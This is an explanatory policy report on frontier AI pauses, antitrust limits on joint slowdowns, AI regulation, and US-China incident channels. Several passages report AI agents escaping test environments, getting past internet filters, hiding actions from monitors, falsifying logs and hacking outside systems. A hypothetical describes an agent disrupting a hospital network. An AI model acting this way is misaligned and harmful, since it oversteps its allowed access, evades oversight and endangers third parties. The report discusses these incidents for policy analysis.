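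A company can also withhold a model quietly. Pondero AI (2026) reported that Anthropic's August risk report described an internal model that beat Mythos 5 on a new benchmark, and that Anthropic had no plan to release it. In the same risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". Whatever its reason for keeping the model private, Anthropic gave up sales but could still learn from the model, so its research did not necessarily suffer.

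### Pauses in training

In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on the original GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI also put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Astra began reaching customers on 3 September.

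Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that developers need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that nothing guaranteed they would take that time. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left, including its head of safety systems, so fewer experienced people remained to judge when the company was ready.

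Anthropic's summer pause followed similar failures, in which its models had reached outside computer systems during tests. The company stopped some cybersecurity tests before release and paused riskier parts of reinforcement learning. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. However, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observed of the two companies that "neither is stopping."

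OpenAI's summer repairs weren't enough. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a model in training got past a weak internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot while trying to identify someone mentioned in a blog. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. An automatic shutdown had failed, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

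OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. It set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the internet. The company fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October. It said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

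The public learned of the restart only on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards in use, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that they had not verified this. So OpenAI alone decided that it was safe to continue. Its customers could still use its products during the pause, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began.

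Anthropic's delay in the autumn was different because, according to Amodei, no incident or credible suspicion of one had caused it. The company postponed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January. It said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't good enough by then.

Anthropic says that during the delay it is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It says it has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that before adopting major changes to its training methods, the company will check whether they make models harder to monitor. But some of this work might have taken weeks anyway, and outsiders can't tell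 how much of the delay was a sacrifice.

New products kept coming out before the announcement, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. It has also delayed full internal use of one model, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

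Anthropic's smallest step is a 14-day wait before a new model is allowed to help build its successors. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. He suggests that an embedded evaluator could judge which work counts as exempt safety work. Tech Trenches notes, however, that he doesn't say whether anyone will check that the wait is observed or publish a record of what the model did during it.

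### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic first disclosed the pretraining delay on 26 October, in its IPO prospectus. It wrote that it had "recently" chosen to delay a new model by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. It also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company thought such pauses might delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals.

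Anthropic said in its S-1 that other companies might not adopt similar safety measures (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). It also warned that if AI speeds up AI research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's list filled 93 of 335 pages, so the warning doesn't prove that safety work has slowed the company much. But a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the disclosure is better evidence than Anthropic's later essay that the company moved the start of training.

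The prospectus also gives evidence of how long Anthropic would be willing to wait. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the company would not slow frontier development alone, because it thinks doing so is worthwhile only if the whole industry takes part. In his reading, its main business plan is to automate AI research with AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. That plan is compatible with a six-week delay but not a year-long halt.

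Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could survive a pause. But it also owed about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years. It can't cancel most of them, so it would still have to pay if a delay reduced its sales.

### Google's autumn

A company that is trying to catch up may keep launching while its rivals wait, as Google did. It had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 but dropped it after months of delays and fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic. After Argon's general release in October, Google launched Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November.

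Google was moving less quickly than four releases in five weeks suggests, since Hydrogen was a cheap model for quick tasks and Neon was adapted from Carbon. But Google did catch up. Neon scored 61 and Carbon 60 on the index that ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second with 62, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2 with 65. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", as Freedom Bunker reported. Seeing those signs is a reason to adopt a waiting period like Anthropic's, but Google did not announce one.

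Google had also had an accident. In May, its AI hacked into three companies during a security test, partly by guessing passwords. Google told the public in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

### Three explanations

Accidents may explain some of the restraint. OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's summer pause all followed breaches. But no accident explains the withholding of Mythos, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests. Google's breach apparently led to no public pause. Publicity may matter as much as the accident, since the Hugging Face incident was widely known within days, while almost nobody knew about Google's breach for four months.

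A more cynical explanation is that companies slow down only when they have little to lose. OpenAI's pause in September lasted 11 days. Anthropic led the index when it announced its delay, and its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic was also joining several global share indexes at the close, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, though it evidently didn't frighten them.

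Other safeguards have cost Anthropic more. Amodei told Calvin that the company's filters against biological weapons also block legitimate scientists, and that competitors win customers by advertising looser filters (thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He has kept the filters anyway. Withholding Mythos for four months was also expensive, because the lead usually changes about every seven weeks. In his second essay, Amodei called the recent delays to releases and internal use costly too (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

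The record suggests that companies do restrain themselves, but that they can reverse this restraint. Accidents often prompt it, competition limits how long it lasts, and the company decides when it ends. Anthropic will judge its own readiness in January, as OpenAI did on 1 October. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that developers needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

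Competition has therefore weakened promises about the future more than precautions in the present. A company can estimate what it would lose by pausing for two weeks, and it can end the pause early, but it can't estimate what it would lose by promising to stop whatever its rivals do. This is worrying because in the most dangerous cases a developer might have to stop for months while a rival catches up. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet halted training for that long.

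The record of 2027 could show which explanation is right:

| What companies do | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Delay models for months because of test results, with no recent accident | Restraint doesn't depend on incidents |
| Pause less often as the Hugging Face breach recedes | Restraint mainly follows incidents |
| Keep a pause going after a rival takes the lead or customers leave | Companies will pay a high price for safety |
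| Pause only when they are ahead or have nothing ready to sell | Restraint happens mainly when it is cheap |
| Shorten a pause or drop a waiting rule once a rival overtakes them | Restraint is revocable, and competition ends it |

Anthropic's decision in January will be an early test of whether a company can hold back under pressure. Starting training on schedule would be weak evidence either way, because six weeks may have been enough time for the safety work. If a rival has passed Anthropic by then and Anthropic still waits because its safety work isn't finished, that would be the best evidence so far that a company can hold back. If Anthropic loses the lead and starts early, that would be evidence that companies can't.

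Outsiders could judge future delays more easily if companies gave evaluators the planned start date and restart conditions before each pause. METR's staff at Anthropic could then check whether the company met those conditions or changed them when a competitor released something better.

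## Can companies lawfully agree to slow down, and can the law bind them all?

A company could sustain a long pause more easily if its rivals had promised to pause too. But such a promise may break American antitrust law, which protects competition between companies. AI users have already sued four developers over calls for a slowdown. A law covering every frontier developer would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a government instead of making a deal with one another.

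### Why a slowdown resembles a cartel

When oil producers agree to pump less, their customers pay more. AI companies that agreed to develop more slowly could hurt customers without raising prices. Suppose each company would have improved its chatbot every three months, but they all agree to do it every six. Someone who pays $20 a month still spends $240 a year but gets two improvements instead of four.

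Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read the law to forbid only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements nearly always harm competition, so courts treat them as illegal per se, which means a company can't defend them by showing that they did some good. Agreements to fix prices or limit output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, examining the circumstances to decide whether the agreement helps competition more than it harms it.

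A promise not to compete can pass the second test. In a 1711 English case, a man sold his bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer, but only in the bakery's area and for a limited time. The judges upheld the promise because people would pay less for a business if the seller could open another next door.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the precedent that should most worry AI companies. The society told its 69,000 members not to compete on price. It argued that engineers who had to bid low would cut corners and endanger the public, which is close to the argument that competition makes AI developers careless. The court rejected the society's argument without deciding whether cheap engineering was dangerous. It called the defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and held that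 nobody can defend an agreement on the ground that competition itself is harmful.

The rule of reason is therefore narrower than it sounds. If an AI pact prevented a disaster but left customers with worse products, a court might refuse to count preventing the disaster in the pact's favour. The companies would have a better chance of defending the pact if they could show that it improved competition, for example by giving buyers a trustworthy way to compare the safety of models.

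AI companies' most useful precedent may be *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about limits on televised college football. The Court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on rules. It added that if only one college adopted strict rules for its players, it might soon be unable to compete. AI companies make a similar argument about adopting strict safety rules alone. However, they can make AI models without agreeing on a pace. The NCAA also lost the case, because its plan put fewer games on television and raised the price.

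### From sharing threats to setting the pace

Most of the cooperation that safety researchers want is probably lawful. The law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks companies may test models jointly and share information about threats, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026). But it considers the rule of reason a fragile defence for a pact to slow innovation. The table runs from the safest kind of agreement to the riskiest:

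| What the companies agree to do | Likely legal treatment | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks, flaws and accidents | Rule of reason, probably lawful | They share technical facts, not business plans |
| Test models jointly | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Each company still decides what to build and when to sell it |
| Require the same safety checks before release | Rule of reason, but less certain | The checks could delay products or shut out a competitor |
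| Coordinate release dates | Serious risk of being illegal per se | Customers lose the benefit of rivals trying to be first |
| Limit the speed of development or the computing power used in training | Greatest risk of being illegal per se | The companies have agreed to produce less |

An agreement's place in the table could depend on its details. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a promise to slow down together with a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Amodei's capability thresholds fall in between. Companies might agree, for instance, that a model able to break into software by itself must pass certain checks before they develop it further. If they all knew the checks took three months, this would come close to agreeing on a three-month delay, even though it wouldn't set anyone's speed.

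Embedded evaluators raise fewer legal problems, because each company can admit them without consulting its rivals. The legal risk would return if an evaluator told one company when another planned to train its next model, though a company deciding whether to hold back needs roughly that information. An evaluator could reduce the risk by reporting to a government agency, or by publishing only whether a company had kept its own public commitments.

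The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of some joint research. Courts judge qualifying ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement can limit the damages they might owe. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for agreements to slow AI development. A joint laboratory for safety research would fit the law much better than a joint decision to stop training.

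### The case against four AI companies

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and they claim that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

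The plaintiffs' lawyers rely almost entirely on executives' public statements to prove that there was an agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the essay the day it appeared. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The lawyers also cite the July letter in which AI company employees complained of pressure not to slow down alone.

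Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk, and they cite Altman's remark that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption as evidence that it went ahead anyway. If courts accept this reasoning, executives will have a good reason not to ask publicly whether cooperation is legal.

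The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs want a court order against the alleged agreement and three times the damages they can prove. If slower progress made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of ten million people, the harm over a year would be $120 million, and the companies could owe $360 million.

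SpaceXAI has tried to leave the case by invoking arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. Koenig (2026) reported on 27 October that the plaintiffs opposed this. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that by 16 November a federal judge had refused to let the company separate itself from the case. The ruling is procedural and does not decide whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

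The companies could argue that praising an essay isn't a promise to follow it. Musk's whole comment was "Dario is right." In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, since rivals often behave alike without one. These rivals haven't behaved alike. Google launched four frontier models in the autumn, and no competitor publicly matched Anthropic's training delay. Lehane's remark is harder for the companies to explain, though it matters whether they spent those weeks discussing tests or speed.

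The case also shows why conditional commitments are legally risky. When a company promises to pause if its rivals do, these plaintiffs could call that an offer. A promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do would be safer in court, but Anthropic dropped that kind of promise in February because it didn't want to stop alone.

### Should companies get an exemption?

Amodei publicly asked for permission to hold certain conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about something larger, a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The difference matters because most officials who rejected an exemption were defending the companies' freedom to cooperate on safety, which is easier to reconcile with existing law than a slowdown.

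The two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. Mondaq collected the views of their current and former leaders:

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use both to keep competitors out.
- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law left enough room to coordinate on safety. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.
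- Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said AI companies were already subject to laws against dangerous or defective products.
- Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor under Biden, said the law didn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, so companies didn't need an exemption for it.

Woodward alluded to the two agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity. In it, the agencies told companies that they were unlikely to get into trouble for sharing technical information about cyberattacks if they designed the exchange properly. For example, companies could warn one another about the signs of a particular attack, because those signs revealed nothing about prices or business plans.

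A similar statement on AI could help a lot. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI might have wanted to tell its rivals exactly how its agents got out of their test environment. Clear guidance would let its engineers share that information without first asking a lawyer whether doing so would break antitrust law. But the 2014 statement does little for companies that want to coordinate their release dates or the pace of development.

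Woodward's department was reportedly considering new guidance. It can also issue a business review letter, in which it tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan they have described. But guidance and letters only describe how an agency intends to use its own powers. Customers and state governments can still sue, although a judge may find the guidance or letter persuasive. The subscribers' case could have gone ahead even if Woodward had approved of everything the companies were doing.

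Most of the antitrust experts consulted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance instead. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. Another feared that if agencies accepted safety as an excuse for weaker competition, companies would soon offer other social goals as excuses. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request a ruse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of Vinson & Elkins thinks companies can already cooperate more than the argument about a waiver suggests.

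The critics are probably right about testing and sharing information about threats. Their answer is weaker for someone who thinks the companies must slow down together, because existing law protects that least. Congress could write a narrow exemption, as it did in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has been investigating OpenAI, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for AI companies.

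An exemption would also allow companies to slow down together, but it wouldn't require them to. A company that was behind could refuse to join, and any member could leave when it saw a chance to win.

### Making every company follow the same rule

In the assurance game described earlier, a law that punishes cheating can give companies enough confidence in one another to show restraint. It can even help in a prisoner's dilemma. If a company gets 5 from racing alone and 4 from mutual restraint, a fine of 2 lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3, so a company whose rival shows restraint does better by doing the same.

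Companies are also in a stronger legal position when a law requires them to slow down than when they make a private deal to do so. The subscribers' lawyers emphasise that no agency has compelled the alleged slowdown.

Courts can also impose limits. On 12 November, nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control. Their suit names Meta and the four companies in the antitrust case, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*. Those four now face claims that they agreed to go too slowly and that they are going dangerously fast. Even if the nonprofits won, an order against the five companies would leave other developers free to continue.

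### Voluntary rules in Washington and London

No court can enforce the White House Accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company. NDTV Profit reported that Trump described it as "morally binding". The companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but the accord doesn't limit capability or let an auditor stop a release.

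The Accord doesn't protect the companies from antitrust law either. Legal 500 points out that subscribers were already suing the companies for allegedly agreeing on voluntary standards when the government brought them together and had them do so, without offering any immunity. The terms probably carry little antitrust risk, since a company that hires an auditor can still develop AI as fast as it likes.

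Government testing is voluntary too. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute now called CAISI access to major models before and after release. Britain's AISI has similar arrangements with developers. These institutes can find problems that developers miss. In 2025 CAISI's testers found a way to take over another person's session with ChatGPT Agent, a product that does tasks on the internet. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

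That example suggests testing doesn't have to cause much delay, but it worked because OpenAI wanted to fix the problem. Neither institute can make a company submit a model for testing or block its release, so a company that expects bad results can decline.

### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, which could reveal some dangers before a model is released to the public.

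The duty to follow the framework lets the state enforce a company's own safety promises, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. But the company writes the framework and can change it as long as it publishes its reasons, which may encourage companies to promise less. Nathan Calvin, for example, complained that Anthropic's framework for California contained no binding rules about internal use. The maximum penalty per violation is also less than 0.001% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June.

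New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. It will require developers to report safety incidents to officials within 72 hours. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

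### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

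This power can stop a model, but a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before selling one. The Act mostly applies to models placed on the European market, and it is less clear how far the Commission could control a model that an American company used only in its own laboratory. The Commission couldn't order that company to stop selling in America.

The rules differ most in whether they let anyone stop a release:

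| Rule | Disclosure | Testing | Power to stop a release | Who or what escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | To auditors and a board committee | Audits, with no required model tests | No | Companies that didn't sign, and signatories that break their word |
| CAISI and AISI | By agreement with the developer | Yes, by government experts | No | Developers that decline |
| California | Public frameworks and model reports, and incident reports to the state | Developers describe their own tests | No | Smaller companies, from most duties |
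| New York, from 2027 | Similar to California, with faster incident reports | Developers describe their own tests | No | Smaller companies, from most duties |
| EU | Documents and incident reports to regulators | Required for the most capable models, and the Commission can run its own | Yes, within the EU | Military uses, and models kept off the European market |

Thresholds based on computing power can also miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the European and Californian limits. A lower threshold would cover more such models, but it would also cover more models that are harmless.

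### Congress and the states

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. Amodei's five principles and the Sanders–Casar ban would go much further than the state laws, because each would let federal officials stop development before release. As of 30 November, neither was law, and most Republicans in Congress had followed Trump in opposing broad regulation.

Congress could also weaken the existing rules through pre-emption, which means overriding state law with federal law, if it blocked state laws without passing anything comparable. Companies reasonably want to follow one set of rules instead of fifty. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

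In December 2025 Trump tried another route, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the states keep their powers unless a court or Congress takes them away. Amodei has proposed a federal minimum that states could exceed. This would give companies less uniformity but would protect the public if the federal law turned out to be weak.

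### Have these rules slowed anyone down?

There is little sign that disclosure laws have slowed frontier developers. California's law was in force throughout 2026, and the top-ranked model still changed every few weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic attributed their pauses to breaches, worrying test results or their own safety plans, not to a state law. Writing a report takes staff and time, but a company can usually do it while training continues.

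Strict regulation can delay a product in one place without slowing the technology. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new version of its Llama model from the EU because European regulation was unpredictable, but it kept developing the model. Its complaint was mainly about privacy law, so this isn't evidence about the AI Act's safety rules. As of early December 2026, the Commission had been able to enforce those rules for only four months.

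In the clearest case of delay, the US government held back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 in June 2026 without publishing a testing standard that other developers could follow.

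## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

American law can't bind a Chinese developer, so a limit covering both countries would need an agreement between their governments. As of December 2026, the two governments have been discussing AI for about three years. They have promised to warn each other about accidents and to keep people in control of some dangerous decisions, but they haven't agreed to slow anything down.

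They have put very little of this into a shared text. After most meetings each government publishes its own account, and the American one usually claims more:

| Subject | What both governments have said | What only American officials have said |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers of powerful AI have a duty to test it (2023) | The two countries expect to exchange testing methods |
| Nuclear weapons | People should control the decision to use them (2024) | |
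| Accidents | The two countries will set up a channel for AI incidents (2026) | |
| Military AI | AI should stay under human control (2026) | AI may not launch major military operations by itself |
| Other limits | | There will be "joint guardrails" |

### From Bletchley to Lima

The testing duty comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed at a summit in England in November 2023. In it, the United States and China both accepted that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration isn't binding and sets no limits. In 2024 the two countries co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly, and those aren't binding either.

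Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to start government talks on AI, according to China's state news agency, as quoted by the Greek outlet InfoCom (2023). Officials held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and then published separate accounts instead of a joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. No second round followed while Biden was president.

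In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's summary of the meeting made the same point, making this the two countries' clearest shared commitment to human control. But it covers only the decision itself, so either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might simply follow the recommendation.

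### The September agreement

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. He seemed to expect China to accept American rules, since AsiaOne quotes him as saying the United States would put in "US best practices, US values" and then spread them to the world.

Four months later Bessent was still trying to start work on a protocol. On 20 September he met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a line for reporting AI incidents. Bessent also wanted the two countries to agree on the main dangers, such as agents that nobody can control, according to Lee Sang-min (2026) of the Korean news agency Newspim. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks left out chip export controls.

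Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and both governments then announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Beijing still calls the talks an AI dialogue.

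The White House announced a channel between two countries, but a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman also called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the UN to have a central role (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). This difference hasn't mattered yet, because the two governments can warn each other about accidents without deciding who should govern AI globally.

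The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. China's commerce ministry said Bessent and He would lead it, and that they had already held the first session and would hold the next by the end of November (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The link to trade gives the dialogue two powerful sponsors, but it also means a fight over tariffs could interrupt it. The trade truce expires in January 2027 unless the two countries extend it again.

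### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, a week before Trump left for Asia. He said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to compare how they test powerful models before release and how they keep people in charge of AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings, but warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

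China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to Hong Kong's Phoenix TV (2026), he called for cooperation on trade, technology and culture but didn't mention testing AI models. So the Chinese side hadn't publicly confirmed the exchange of testing methods that the American side expected.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Centrum.cz noted in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems in its account of the meeting.

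Bessent also described the military understanding in two ways. He first said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no *major* operation should begin without a person. Under the first rule, a drone would need permission to attack a single truck, while under the second, a general could approve an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has defined a major action or explained how anyone would check compliance.

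On the day of Bessent's interview, Trump announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". He gave no details or date, so he may have meant the military understanding, the incident channel or something new. The day before, Fox News had reported that he said both leaders wanted regulations (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). So far, only Trump has announced the guardrails, and only as an intention.

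The trip produced one written text, a joint statement by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin on subjects including UN reform, energy supplies and reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) doesn't list AI among those subjects.

### The missing November round

Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the dialogue's November round for the 27th, but as of 4 December there was no clear public record that they had met.

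Bessent and He may have treated the Shenzhen summit as the next round, although five days later a caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the round as due in November. They may instead have met privately or postponed the round. According to United Daily News, China's commerce ministry announced that a trade working group on agriculture had met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. Because the ministry publicised that meeting, its apparent silence about AI is weak evidence of a postponement.

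A short delay wouldn't mean the dialogue had failed. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their officials may have wanted to save any results for that summit. But a long delay would be a bad sign, because the Geneva talks also ended with no second round.

### How an incident channel would work

Most of the planned channel's work would happen long before a president picked up a phone, though people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology, told the American state broadcaster VOA what the two governments would need.

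Both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government can't warn anyone about an accident it hasn't heard of. The United States has no general federal law requiring such reports, and California's usual 15-day deadline is too long when an agent is still running. China's binding rules might not cover an accident during an internal test.

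The governments would then need to decide which incidents to report to each other. Triolo suggests including cases in which an agent gets into websites or other internet systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's threshold would alert officials before an agent did much damage, but it would also produce more notices than Chan's, and officials might learn to ignore them if most turned out to be trivial. It was unclear in September which incidents would count, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

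Technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes, would handle the notices. The staff would also need rules to protect sensitive details, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on those rules. A company will be reluctant to report an accident honestly if its report might reveal its training methods to a Chinese rival.

### An agent in a foreign hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets online and breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu to use its computers. The hospital's records system fails, and doctors cancel operations. Australia has already reported a milder incident, saying that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

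Without a channel, Chinese investigators would see that an intruder from American servers had disabled a hospital. If the agent had falsified its logs, as OpenAI's agents tried to do at Hugging Face, the incident would look even more like a deliberate attack. China might then retaliate for an attack nobody in America had ordered.

With a working channel, the response might go like this:

1. The company discovers what its agent has done, shuts it down and reports the accident to the American government.
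2. American technical staff decide that disrupting a hospital is above the threshold.
3. They tell their Chinese counterparts when the agent entered, which internet addresses it used, how to recognise any copies it left behind and what the company has done to stop it.
4. Chinese staff pass this on to the hospital and report whether the intrusion has ended.
5. If people have died or the agent is still spreading, senior officials take over.

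The two countries' leaders would probably stay out of it unless the harm was severe. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks the leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

The victim may notice the attack first, as Hugging Face did. It disclosed its breach four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. If the hospital case followed the same course, a channel that only let the responsible country report an attack would be useless for four days. Beijing must also be able to ask whether the agent is American, and Washington needs a quick way to ask every company that might have lost control of one.

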